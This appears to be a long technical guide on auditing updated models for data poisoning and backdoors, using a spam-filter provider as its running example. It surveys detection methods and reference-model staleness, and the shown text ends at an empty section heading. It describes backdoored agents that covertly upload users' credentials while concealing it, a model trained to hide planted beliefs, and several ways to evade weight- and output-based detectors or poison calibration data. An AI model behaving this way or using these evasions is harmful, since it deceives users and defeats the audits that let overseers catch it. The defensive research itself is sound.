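If the classes varied independently, D² could be found by taking the number of standard deviations by which each class differs from its average, squaring it, and adding up the squares. MIST raises an alarm if D² exceeds the 99.9th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per class, which is 29.6 for ten classes. An update that moved every class's histogram two standard deviations further than usual would score 10 × 2² = 40 and set off the alarm, although no single class would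 look unusual on its own.

The 99.9% figure means one false alarm in 1,000 clean updates if the distances follow a normal distribution, but fifteen practice updates are too few to check that. The ranking rule for flip rates doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it would only guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 16.

Pasini and colleagues tested MIST on four image datasets: everyday objects, house numbers, traffic signs and faces. They used eight backdoor attacks, with triggers ranging from a visible patch to a slight warping of the whole image, and repeated each combination ten times with one poisoned and one clean model. MIST's average accuracy after a single update was 0.95. The best of three other detectors reached 0.75, but those detectors examine a single model without a clean reference. Some of MIST's lead may therefore come from having a reference, which is encouraging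 for an auditor who has one.

MIST detected 286 of 320 poisoned models, or 89%. Its accuracy was higher than that because half of the tested models were clean and it flagged none of them. On the face dataset, accuracy was 0.86 and MIST missed 23 of 80 poisoned models, which the researchers attribute to the great variety of the face images. The hardest attack to detect overall used a faint wave pattern as its trigger, and MIST missed 10 of the 40 models poisoned this way.

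The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it seems. Each rival method's false-alarm count is almost always the same for all eight attacks on a dataset, which suggests that the researchers reused the same ten clean models. If so, they tested only 40 different clean models, and the true false-alarm rate could still be about 7%. False alarms also appeared after a further clean update.

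The mail provider would have to adapt the method because its filter reads text, has only two classes, and gets monthly updates that are small compared with the original training set. Practice updates that double the amount of data would probably move the histograms further than a monthly update does, which would set the alarm threshold too high. The provider should therefore use practice updates of the usual size.

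*EntropyScan* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that takes much less computation, designed for language models that also read images. When such a model answers a question about a picture, it gives some parts of the picture more weight, or attention, than others. EntropyScan measures how evenly the first layer spreads this attention, then compares the suspect with the developer's official model on a small set of clean examples. It raises an alarm if, when one result is drawn at random from each model, the suspect's result is further from the official model's typical value at least 80% of the time.

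In tests on two model families and three attacks, the method's average F1 score, which reflects both missed detections and false alarms, was 98.5%. Each check took about four seconds on four GPUs. But the method derives its normal range from the official model alone, and legitimate fine-tuning may change which parts of the input a model attends to. An auditor should first check that the 80% cut-off doesn't flag clean updates of the same model.

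### Training a clean model for comparison

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to account for legitimate changes. They planted a backdoor in agents that run commands on a user's computer. The agents were built on two open language models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. When the system date is in 2026, a poisoned agent adds a command that uploads the user's credentials. In the main tests, the poisoned agents did this on at least 99.6% of requests with the trigger and never mentioned it in their replies.

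The researchers also fine-tuned a benign model with the same recipe and the same conversations, but without the poisoned copies. A model like this is a clean counterpart, which means a new model that an operator trains by the current recipe on vetted data. They then measured how far each fine-tuned model had moved from the base model. For each block of weights, they calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic,

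KS = max |F_tuned(w) − F_base(w)|,

where F(w) is the share of weights in the block that are no larger than w, and the maximum is over all values of w. The largest KS value among the blocks is the model's drift.

| Model size | Drift of benign model | Drift of poisoned model | Ratio | Ratio after equal training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 | 1.95 |
| 8 billion | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 | 1.25 |

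The benign 8-billion-parameter model drifted about four times as far as the poisoned 4-billion-parameter model, so any fixed limit on drift that flagged the poisoned model would also have flagged the benign one. The last column is the fairer comparison because the poisoned models trained on about twice as much data and for twice as many steps.

The evidence is weak because the researchers trained only one benign model of each size. Another benign model might have drifted 25% further by chance. They suggest raising an alarm at a ratio of 1.3, but the larger model would not have reached that ratio after equal training. They also compared activations on 500 requests without the trigger. The poisoned 8-billion-parameter model had moved 1.20 times as far from the base as the benign one, but the ratio for the smaller model was only 1.04.

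The method requires the suspect's training recipe, which an outsider may not know and a dishonest publisher can misstate. An operator auditing its own model should have the recipe. It is harder for the mail provider to get enough vetted mail to train a clean counterpart. The provider should train several counterparts to measure how much their drift varies.

Pallakonda and colleagues also tested methods that don't compare weights:

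- Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a language model's word choices more random, sometimes brought out the malicious command without the trigger. At the highest setting, it appeared on 2.1% to 4.1% of ordinary requests. The benign models never produced it in 12,000 high-temperature trials. The researchers knew which command to look for, but an auditor with a reference model could sample both versions and look for commands that only the current one produces.
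- A monitor that checks each command before it runs caught all 3,181 malicious commands and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. All the malicious commands were identical, so the test says little about other attacks.
- Standard benchmarks for safety and truthfulness did not separate the poisoned models from the benign ones.

Training records would not have revealed the backdoor either. In one set of four runs with the same amounts of clean and poisoned data, the final training losses were within 0.007 of each other, while the attack's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

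### Reading a trigger from the weights

A measure of total drift can suggest that something is wrong, but it doesn't identify the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tries to read part of the trigger phrase directly from the weights. The test models answered questions about capital cities. The poisoned ones agreed with any wrong answer the user suggested, but only if the question began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:".

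The method starts from the change in each table of weights, called a matrix:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference).

Inside a language model, a list of numbers represents each token, and each layer multiplies this list by its matrices. Let x(k) be the typical list for token k when it reaches a given layer, which the auditor measures by running the trusted base model. The size of the result when ΔW acts on this list,

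σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖,

shows how much the update changed the way that layer reads the token. Khilar averages σ over related matrices in the same layer.

On its own, σ is almost useless. Some tokens are sensitive to any update of a given base model, and the σ values of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore trains several clean models, compares them in pairs, and calculates

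z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of σ(k) over the clean pairs. The method scans the early layers and reports the word with the highest z. For "Quartz ledger:", it reported "ledger" out of a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar fixed the method in advance and then tested it on new triggers. The top candidate word was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, which came from two model families. The method doesn't require running the suspect model, which is safer if the model might do something harmful. An auditor can then search the logs of the paired run for a candidate word, or add it to test messages and see whether the two versions disagree.

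The highest z can also serve as an alarm. Khilar set the threshold at the largest value that held-out clean models had produced, and every backdoored model exceeded it. In a later test, two of six clean models also exceeded it, by 5% and 6%. Khilar had trained both at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights.

The remedy was to rescale each model's weight changes, layer by layer, to the typical size for clean models before comparing them. This removed both false alarms and still detected every backdoored model in that run. But the run included only six clean models, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%. The mail provider should check whether its engineers changed the learning rate between March and April before treating an alarm as a sign of poisoning.

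Khilar also looked for ways to defeat the method and found two that work:

- An attacker can train the backdoor only into deeper layers and fill the scanned layers with random changes. The method then failed on all eight models, and the backdoor worked as well as before.
- An attacker can add a penalty during training that keeps the trigger's σ small. The method then named the wrong word every time, again at no cost to the attacker. The trigger still ranked first in some individual layers, so a longer list of candidates might have included it.

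Both tricks require control of the training process, which a spammer does not have. Someone who controls training could also use the kinds of backdoor that Choudhary et al. and Bogdanov et al. proved undetectable from the weights.

Finding the trigger does not repair the model. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The tests also used only one artificial task and models of at most half a billion parameters. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, but an attacker who poisons a spam filter may need a far smaller share, which could make the poisoning harder to detect.

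### Finding out what an update taught the model

Poisoning can also give a language model a general tendency, such as favouring one company's products, that needs no trigger. *Diff Mining*, the method by Kocher and colleagues that counts which tokens' scores rise most often, can find such changes. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. For each token v that might follow a text x, Diff Mining calculates

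Δ(v, x) = logit_current(v, x) − logit_reference(v, x).

Under the suggested settings, the auditor lists the 100 tokens with the largest increases at each of the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts. That gives 30,000 lists and 3 million entries. If the vocabulary had 100,000 tokens and the increases were random, each token would appear on about 30 lists, so a token on thousands of lists would stand out.

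These counts can reveal a change too small to alter the model's output. If an update raises the score of "chocolate" everywhere, but never enough to make it the top choice in an ordinary sentence, the two versions can produce identical text even though the word has moved up the list.

Diff Mining uncovered some of the biases that other researchers had planted in a 70-billion-parameter model. They had taught the model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, then trained it to hide them. Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training. "Chocolate" was among the top tokens, and one of the beliefs was that reward models prefer recipes that contain it. "Kotlin", the name of a programming language, matched another belief. An auditor who relied on the list of top tokens might still have missed up to two-thirds of the beliefs.

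The choice of text also affects the results. Spanish and multilingual texts revealed colour words, which matched a belief about Spanish answers, and mathematics problems revealed a belief about odds. An auditor could therefore use logged live requests as well as general web text, to cover the subjects the deployed model handles.

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which averages the difference between two models' activations on ordinary text and translates the result into tokens. They diluted the fine-tuning data with up to twice as much unrelated text. Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens than ADL at every mixing ratio. An AI agent investigating the models also did better with Diff Mining's token list than with ADL's.

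An auditor given a list of words must still work out what the model learned. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* tests a method that produces full descriptions instead. Both versions answer 1,000 real user requests, and another language model notes how each pair of answers differs. Software groups similar notes, and that language model summarises each group in a sentence. The method worked about as well as a more complex one based on a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into recognisable features, and its descriptions were usually more general. For instance, it reported that one model used tables to organise information, where the autoencoder method reported more vertical bars and hyphens.

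In one test, the researchers fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice. Both methods detected the harmful advice, although it affected only 3.4% of the answers. Only the simple method detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

Both methods failed on a model that researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. The answers to the 1,000 requests never stated this assumption, so neither method had anything to describe. Diff Mining might do better here because it uses the scores of words the model did not write, but Kocher and colleagues did not report a test on this model. An auditor without access to scores or weights can still use the written descriptions, because they require only the models' answers.

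### When the methods fail

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several of these approaches. A method succeeded if a word naming the backdoor appeared among its top ten tokens. The best method, which translates weight changes into words, succeeded in 11 of 12 settings.

They then tried to hide the backdoors. Diff Mining and ADL could easily fail if the attacker penalised the model during training for giving the backdoor's words any probability on clean inputs, but the weight methods still worked. Reordering the network's hidden units could defeat the weight methods but did not affect Diff Mining or ADL. No single method withstood both tricks, so an auditor who suspects someone with control over training should use at least one method of each kind.

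Reordering the weights defeats subtraction because the model still computes the same outputs, but each weight has moved to a different place in the file, so subtracting one file from the other compares unrelated numbers. An operator who retrains from scratch with new random starting weights creates a similar problem without any attacker. Subtracting weights is therefore suitable only if the current model was fine-tuned from the reference, or if both came from the same base model.

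A harmless update can also look like a backdoor. Suppose the April filter has learned from clean data that a new bank's footer is a sign of legitimate mail. It now responds strongly to one phrase, as it would to a trigger. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) reports that, to its authors' knowledge, earlier tests of weight-based detectors included no clean models with harmless rules as narrow as a backdoor. The false-alarm rates from those tests may therefore understate how often the detectors would wrongly flag a filter that learns such rules every month.

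An auditor may also want to compare the current model with one of a different design, such as a second reference built on another base model to guard against a poisoned ancestor. Crosscoders allow this comparison by learning a common set of features from both models' activations. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) describes a version that reserves some features for each model to make differences easier to find. In a simulation with known answers, this version found more of the real differences but also produced more false ones. In real models, it found features such as support for Chinese Communist Party positions and a mechanism for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. These are broad differences between models from different developers, and a narrow backdoor may be harder to find.

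### Choosing a method

Every method in the table needs a trusted reference or base model. The third column lists what else the auditor has to trust.

| Method | Access needed | Trusted data needed | Main cost | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIST (Pasini and colleagues) | Activations of both versions | The clean training set and clean test images | 15 practice updates, each starting from scratch | Image classifiers of one design |
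| EntropyScan (Ge and colleagues) | Attention values inside both models | A small set of clean examples | About 4 seconds on four GPUs | Two families of vision-language models |
| Drift against a clean counterpart (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Weights and the training recipe | Enough vetted data to fine-tune a model | About 2 GPU-hours for each fine-tune | Language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters |
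| Reading the trigger (Khilar) | Weights of the suspect and its base model | Six clean fine-tunes, which can be for another task | The fine-tunes, plus under 15 minutes on one GPU | Language models with up to 0.5 billion parameters |
| Diff Mining (Kocher and colleagues) | Output scores for all tokens, and a shared vocabulary | None; ordinary text is enough | Scoring about 30,000 positions with each model | Language models with up to 70 billion parameters |
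| Written descriptions (*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*) | Answers only | None; real user requests are enough | 1,000 answers from each model, plus a third model to compare them | Language models with 7 and 9 billion parameters, and two versions of Google's Gemini |
| Crosscoders (Jiralerspong and Bricken) | Activations of both models | None; general text and chats are enough | Training on 100 million pairs of activations | Language models with 8 and 20 billion parameters |

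None of these tests used a two-label text filter like the mail provider's. Before relying on a method, the provider can make several copies of the March filter, update some with clean mail and others with mail containing a backdoor the provider designed, and check whether it can use the method to distinguish the two groups. It should keep these copies isolated from the live system.

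## How an ageing reference loses reliability

Comparisons of labels, weights and activations work best when the two versions are similar enough for an unusual difference to stand out. The reference stays fixed after the operator saves it, while the mail and the current model keep changing, so harmless differences build up. These differences make the reference stale, meaning less useful for comparison.

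### Three sources of staleness

New kinds of input are one source of disagreement between the reference and the deployed model. Suppose that in June, spammers start sending adverts as QR codes with almost no text. The current filter learns from users' reports to block them. The March filter had no such messages in its training data and lets most of them through. The two filters then disagree on thousands of messages, although neither is poisoned.

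Correct answers can also change while the messages look the same. If a shop lets its web address lapse in July and a spammer buys it, mail from that address that would have been legitimate in March is spam by August. The March filter still treats the address as a good sign.

Differences caused by clean updates also accumulate, even on mail whose content and correct labels have not changed. Each update corrects some errors, introduces others and moves some borderline messages across the cut-off. How fast the differences grow depends on how the provider retrains. If 4% of messages are so borderline that each training from scratch labels them at random, any two versions will disagree on about 2% of messages for this reason, whether they are a month or a year apart. If the provider instead continues training last month's filter, each small shift starts from where the previous one ended, so the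 difference can keep growing. In both cases, learning from new data adds further differences.

An auditor can estimate how much each source contributes to the disagreement by running both filters on a sample of March mail that the provider kept out of training. Suppose the filters disagree on 3% of this old mail and 7% of today's. Trained staff relabel the old messages by today's standards and find that a third of the disagreements are on messages whose correct answer has changed. Roughly 1 percentage point of the 7% then comes from changed answers, 2 from accumulated updates, and 4 from new kinds of input. The split is approximate because changed answers may be more common in today's mail than in the old sample, and poisoning could have contributed to any of the three figures.

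### What ageing does to the flip rate

The second provider's filter and its reference each started with an error rate of 2%. Clean updates flipped 2% of labels on average, and the provider set its alarm at 3.5%. Suppose the reference's error rate rises to 6% over a year while the current filter's stays at 2%. The flip rate always lies between the difference and the sum of the two error rates, so without any poisoning

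6% − 2% = 4% ≤ flip rate ≤ 6% + 2% = 8%.

At least 4,000 of the 100,000 daily messages now flip for harmless reasons, and every clean update sets off the alarm.

The trouble probably starts much earlier. At the outset, each filter alone was wrong on 1% of messages, which gave a flip rate of 2%, and both were wrong on another 1%. If the reference's new errors are all on messages that the current filter gets right, the flip rate rises as fast as the reference's error rate. At a third of a percentage point a month, the flip rate passes 3.5% after four and a half months and reaches 6% after a year.

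Investigators also have more benign flips to sort through. In the earlier attack on watch adverts, the 500 poisoned messages made up 20% of all flips. With a benign flip rate of 6%, they would make up about 8%.

### How quickly models go stale

One extra clean update can cause false alarms. MIST, which checks whether an update changed a model's activations more than clean practice updates did, had an average accuracy of 0.95 in its main test. Pasini and colleagues then gave the models another clean update before the one under test, but still used the old practice results for comparison. Accuracy fell to 0.89, a drop they attribute mainly to false alarms.

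The column headings in their table of counts for this test appear to be in the wrong order, but only one reading fits nearly all of the accuracies listed beside the counts. On that reading, MIST flagged 6 of 40 clean models, up from none in the main test, and detected 297 of 320 poisoned models, up from 286. The researchers suggest recomputing the practice results when new clean data becomes available. They did not test a long series of updates.

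New kinds of input can make a classifier fail much more abruptly. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, studied detectors that journals could use to find AI-written text. They took 4,000 abstracts from papers published before ChatGPT and had them rewritten by 23 versions of language models that OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba released between June 2023 and August 2026. They then trained detectors to tell the rewrites from the originals, and set each one to flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

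Detectors usually caught more than 99% of rewrites by the model version they were trained on. A detector trained only on GPT-4's rewrites caught at most 0.6% of those by GPT-5 or any later OpenAI version. But one trained only on rewrites by Alibaba's Qwen2.5 caught 86% of those by Qwen3.8, the newest Qwen version in the study.

Nakajima and Mizuno also trained detectors on all of a vendor's earlier versions and tested them on the next one. These detectors caught at least 85% of rewrites for 18 of 20 new versions, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer. An operator who had seen the detector work on several new versions in a row would have had little warning of these failures.

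The failures largely followed changes in vocabulary. The more the word frequencies of two versions differed, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other. The rank correlation was −0.85, and the relationship remained after the researchers adjusted for the time between releases. The mail provider could compare word frequencies in this month's mail with those in March's without labels. A sudden jump in the difference would suggest new kinds of input, but the comparison could miss a change in the correct answers.

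Updates can also make an alarm level wrong. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied small classifiers that read a language model's activations and flag harmful requests. They set each classifier's threshold to flag 1% of harmless requests, then replaced the language model with an updated version without changing the classifiers or thresholds.

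In 18 tests covering 16 updates, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten, fell by at least half in one and changed less in the other seven. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the test where it fell by at least half, the share of harmful requests that the classifier caught also dropped, from 73.8% to 36.5%.

AUROC, a common measure of a classifier's quality, would not have revealed either failure. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, and it changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 tests. The updates had shifted the scores of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way, which preserved their order but moved many of them across the fixed threshold.

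More training did not necessarily cause more false alarms. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one language model on a set of safety examples. At the worst-affected layer, false alarms were 21 times their target after 25 training steps and 10 times after 100. When they trained on general instructions instead, the figures were 1.6 and 1.4 times.

Neither study compared two versions of one model on live inputs, so the figures do not show how long a spam filter's reference will stay reliable. They are good evidence against setting a fixed expiry date, because some classifiers still worked after several updates and others failed after one.

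### How staleness hides poisoning

A provider with too many false alarms will be tempted to raise the alarm level, which gives an attacker more room. About 25 extra flips in a group of 1,000 messages were originally enough to set off the second provider's 4.5% group alarm. Suppose the group's benign rate rises from 2% to 6%, and its variation between clean updates doubles from 0.5 to 1 point. Chance adds a standard deviation of √(0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000), or 0.75 points, so the total is

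√(0.75² + 1²) = 1.25 points.

To keep the same false-alarm rate for each group, the provider has to raise the alarm threshold to about 10.7%. An attacker can now flip about 46 extra messages in the group without setting off the alarm.

A stale reference can also make the same error as the poisoned model. Suppose the watch seller switches to QR codes and has its accounts report the new adverts as legitimate. The current filter learns to let them through, and the March filter also lets them through because it never learned to recognise them. The paired run records no flip, although honest reports would have taught a clean filter to block these adverts.

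If poisoning makes a two-label filter misclassify every message in a set, the share of those messages on which it disagrees with the reference equals the reference's accuracy on them. Suppose someone had poisoned a current detector to pass every GPT-5 rewrite in Nakajima and Mizuno's experiment, and an auditor had compared it with the detector trained on GPT-4. The two would have disagreed on at most 0.6% of those rewrites. The reference's overall accuracy could still have been high if GPT-5 rewrites were rare.

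In such cases, the warning sign may be too few flips. Filters from clean practice updates would block most of the QR-code adverts and so disagree with the March filter about them. If the current filter agrees with the March filter on these adverts far more often than the practice filters do, the auditor should investigate them. This check works only if the practice data includes the new adverts with correct labels.

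### A rolling reference and slow poisoning

The provider could avoid most staleness by replacing the reference every month and always comparing the current filter with the previous version. This rolling reference keeps benign change small, but an attacker can poison the filter slowly.

Let V(0) be the filter at the start of the year and V(12) the filter after twelve updates. If these two label a message differently, at least one of the updates must have changed its label. Therefore

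flip rate between V(0) and V(12) ≤ sum of the twelve monthly flip rates.

The two sides are equal if no label ever changes back. Suppose an attacker adds 0.5 points to the flip rate each month, on different messages each time. At the second provider, that is one standard deviation above the usual 2%, so it rarely sets off the alarm. By the end of the year, the attacker has changed the labels of

12 × 0.5 = 6% of messages,

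or 6,000 a day. The rolling reference never shows more than one month's share, because last month's version already contains the rest.

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) demonstrated a slow attack of this kind on a detector of unusual traffic in a large computer network. Each week, the detector learned what normal traffic looked like from the previous week's data, excluding anything its last version had flagged. The attacker wanted to flood the network along one route without detection, so they first sent growing amounts of extra traffic along that route, which taught the detector to treat large swings there as normal.

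Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of simulated floods. When the attacker increased the traffic on the affected links by 5% a week, the detector missed 50% of floods after three weeks. With weekly increases of 15%, it missed more than 70%. An attacker who had only one week needed an increase of about 18% to make the detector miss 50%. Three weekly increases of 5% compound to about 16%, so the slow attack needed a similar total increase, but each step was less than a third as large.

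The weekly filtering gave little protection. At growth rates of up to 5%, the detector discarded only about 5% of the attacker's traffic. At 15%, it discarded much more at first, but after a month the poisoned detector discarded no more than in the slower attacks.

Rubinstein and colleagues also built a more robust detector, based on medians and similar statistics that a few extreme values can't move far. When traffic grew by 2% a week for ten weeks, more than half of the floods got past the ordinary detector, but fewer than 20% got past the robust one.

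The researchers simulated these slow attacks on traffic whose normal pattern stayed the same from week to week. In their six months of real measurements, traffic changed so much that the ordinary detector often performed poorly even without an attack. Slow poisoning is probably harder to recognise on a live system, where legitimate changes can look much the same.

### Keeping two references

A fixed reference reveals slow poisoning because the monthly changes add up, while a rolling reference makes a sudden change easier to notice because there are fewer benign flips around it. The provider can run both but needs a separate alarm level for each, based on practice updates that span that reference's age. Otherwise, the provider could mistake 4 points of benign ageing for poisoning, or 4 points of poisoning for ageing.

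Each extra reference is another source of false alarms. Nakajima and Mizuno flagged an abstract if any of their 23 detectors did. Each detector had a false-alarm rate of about 1%, but together they flagged 11.9% of human-written abstracts. If the detectors' errors had been independent, the figure would have been 1 − 0.99^23, or 21%. When the researchers set the thresholds for the whole group together, the combined false-alarm rate fell to about 1%, but the group missed one in six of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. With two references, the Bonferroni correction allots each reference half of the total acceptable false-alarm rate.

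Both references can miss some poisoning. If the watch seller introduces the QR-code adverts slowly, the monthly changes may be too small for the rolling reference to reveal, and the fixed reference may classify the adverts the same way as the poisoned filter.

### Recalibrating the reference

Recalibration keeps the old model but resets a threshold. The provider can raise the alarm level to match recent clean updates, or change the score at which the March filter labels a message spam. Either change takes much less work than training a new model.

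Shire and Kim reset the threshold in nine of their tests, using 1,000 stored harmless requests. The false-alarm rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The classifiers then caught 35% to 72% of harmful requests, which was close to or better than before the update in most tests.

The stored requests were easy to poison. A 1% threshold allows 10 of 1,000 requests to score at or above it. When the researchers replaced 10 of the requests with harmful ones that scored very high, those 10 filled the allowance, so the threshold rose above the score of every harmless request. The classifiers then caught at most 1.7% of harmful requests. The provider should therefore sign and store its calibration mail as carefully as the reference.

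Recent live traffic is a poor substitute, because an attacker can change its mix. Shire and Kim also tried a method that keeps the share of traffic above the threshold constant. When harmful requests rose from 1% to 5% of the traffic, the method raised the threshold. On one of the two datasets, the classifiers then caught only 21% to 23% of harmful requests, compared with 37% to 42% before the update. A spammer could try to raise the threshold in the same way by sending more spam.

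Recalibration also can't make a model recognise new kinds of input. Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors collapsed on some new versions even when the researchers allowed a false-alarm rate of 5% instead of 1%. The March filter needs examples of QR-code adverts before it can recognise them, whatever its threshold.

### Training a clean counterpart

A clean counterpart trains on recent vetted data, so it can learn new kinds of spam and labels that have changed. It also reads the same fields as the current filter, so auditors don't have to invent values for missing fields, as they may with an older filter.

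The vetting is the expensive part. Suppose 1,000 of a month's million user reports are false. If staff check 50,000 of the reports, they will see about 50 false ones, and catching 90% of those leaves about 5. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, so a small vetted dataset may be safer than a large one with the same share of poison. However, a counterpart trained on only 50,000 reports will probably make more mistakes unrelated to poisoning than the current filter does.

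The provider should also include older vetted mail. Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors for the three latest OpenAI versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites, so a model trained only on recent data can miss old attacks. Mixing old and new data did not always solve the problem. A detector trained on rewrites by all 23 versions still missed 34% of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites, and many more training examples did not help.

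The provider can reduce the noise from random training choices by training five counterparts and prioritizing messages on which all five disagree with the current filter. If the counterparts all start from the same downloaded base model as the current filter, they may inherit the same backdoor from that model.

Before a counterpart replaces the March filter, the provider needs separate evidence that the counterpart is clean. It should also run the two side by side for at least a month and investigate the groups in which they disagree most. If it skips this comparison at each replacement, its "fixed" references become a slow rolling reference.

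| Remedy | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | Small monthly changes add up, so slow poisoning shows | Benign flips increase with age, and the reference may agree with poison on new kinds of input |
| Rolling reference | Few benign flips, so a sudden attack stands out | It may already contain the poison |
| Fixed and rolling together | Can reveal both slow and sudden poisoning | More false alarms to control, and slow poisoning on new kinds of input can escape both |
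| Recalibrated reference | Restores the false-alarm rate at low cost | Adds no knowledge of new inputs, and a few poisoned calibration examples can disable it |
| Clean counterpart | Learns recent inputs and answers | Needs vetted data, repeated training and new evidence that it is clean |

### When to retire a reference

The provider should check both the reference's error rate and its false-alarm rate, because either can be low while the other is high. In Shire and Kim's tests, false alarms rose fifteenfold while the ranking of requests hardly changed. Nakajima and Mizuno found the opposite problem in Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It wrongly flagged only 1 of 5,000 human-written abstracts, but it missed most of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

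A workable monthly rule for the second provider is:

1. Have trained staff label 2,000 random messages from the past month, and measure both filters' error rates on them. Start preparing a replacement when the reference's error rate is 1.75 points higher than the current filter's, which is half the original alarm level. Retire the reference when the gap reaches 3.5 points, because every clean update would then set off the original alarm.
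2. Label extra messages from each important group. Stop relying on the reference for any group in which it gets more than 20% wrong, since more than one in five poisoned messages there could pass without a flip.
3. Compare the reference with 20 recent clean practice updates, using an alarm level meant to give false alarms 5% of the time. One alarm is normal, and four or more would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. If there are four or more, recalibrate the alarm level.
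4. After recalibrating, work out the smallest attack that would still set off the alarm. Retire the reference if the provider can't tolerate an attack of that size.

The limits of 1.75 points and 20% are judgements, and a bank might choose lower ones. The 3.5-point limit should stay at the original alarm level, because otherwise the provider could keep extending the reference's life by raising that level. With 2,000 labels, an error rate near 5% has a standard error of about half a point, so more labels are needed when a gap is close to the limit.

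The separate check on each group can catch a problem that averages hide. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controlled the update and wanted the classifier to miss one category of harmful request. For one of the three categories they tried, the attack succeeded in three of five attempts without triggering either of their general checks. A check on labelled examples from each category did catch it, but Shire and Kim designed that check after seeing the attack.

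If the provider relied on user reports instead of staff labels for these checks, an attacker's false reports could lead it to retire the March filter and promote a version that was already poisoned.

A retired reference is still worth keeping because the provider can use it to recheck logged mail from the months when it was reliable, and because its weights record the filter as it was before the later updates.

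## Investigating a divergence and deciding its cause

When a reference that is still reliable sets off an alarm, the auditor has to decide whether honest learning, chance, a fault or poisoning is behind it. It makes sense to start with the cheapest checks:

1. Rule out faults in the pipeline.
2. Group the flips by direction and by source.
3. Get correct labels for a random sample of the flips, and count which version was right.
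4. Use older saved versions to find out when the change began.
5. Retrain without the suspect data.

### Ruling out the pipeline

All the provider's servers run the same April file, so if most of the extra flips come from one server, the model is probably not the cause. Flips that begin on the day engineers install new software also suggest a fault, although an attacker who started a campaign that day would produce the same pattern. The auditor can rerun both filters on the logged inputs. If the extra flips disappear, something in the live system caused them.

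Such faults can be hard to recognise. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, three infrastructure bugs intermittently worsened Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. Users began to complain in early August, but their complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic did not open the investigation that found the bugs until late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

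Rerunning the filters won't reveal a fault that damaged the training data, such as a program that reversed a week of labels. To find such a fault, the auditor has to compare the frozen training set with the original reports.

### Finding out which version was right

The auditor starts with the messages that flipped from spam to legitimate, since those are the flips a spammer wants. The auditor should list the sources of these messages, including both their senders and the accounts whose reports trained the filter on similar messages.

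In the earlier example, the 200 daily watch adverts make up 0.2% of the mail but 4% of the 5,000 flips to legitimate. Suppose the new shop's newsletters make up 1% of the mail and 16% of these flips. Both groups are overrepresented among the flips, the adverts because of an attack and the newsletters because of ordinary learning, so the auditor needs correct labels to tell them apart.

Trained staff therefore label 500 of the flips to legitimate, chosen at random, without seeing what either filter decided. The results might look like this:

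| Group | Flips in the sample | April filter right | March filter right |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shop's newsletters | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Watch adverts | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| All other messages | 400 | 360 | 40 |
| Total | 500 | 440 | 60 |

The April filter outperforms the earlier version by 440 to 60, but it is wrong about every watch advert. An auditor who looked only at the totals would miss this and recommend keeping it. A current model can be better overall and still poisoned on a subgroup, because training on legitimate data improves far more answers than the attacker needs to change.

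Chance is unlikely to explain the errors on the watch adverts. The April filter is wrong on 12% of the sampled flips, and at that rate the probability of 20 errors in 20 independent messages is about 4 × 10^(−19). But if the adverts use only three different texts, they count as only three independent messages, and the probability is 0.12³, or 0.17%. An auditor who searched 100 groups of that kind would have a 16% chance of finding at least one such result by luck, so the group needs a second test on the next day's mail.

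In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) blurred all the training images in two of ten classes and trained an image classifier on the full dataset. On sharp test images, accuracy for those two classes fell from 93.6% to 0.1%, while accuracy for the other eight rose slightly. Overall accuracy dropped from 93.1% to 74.9% because the two classes made up a fifth of the test images. If they had made up 0.2%, like the watch adverts, overall accuracy would hardly have changed.

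A group with ten flips a day would have only one message in this sample on average, so staff should label extra messages from small groups where most messages flip, and report those results separately.

### Warning of harm before labels arrive

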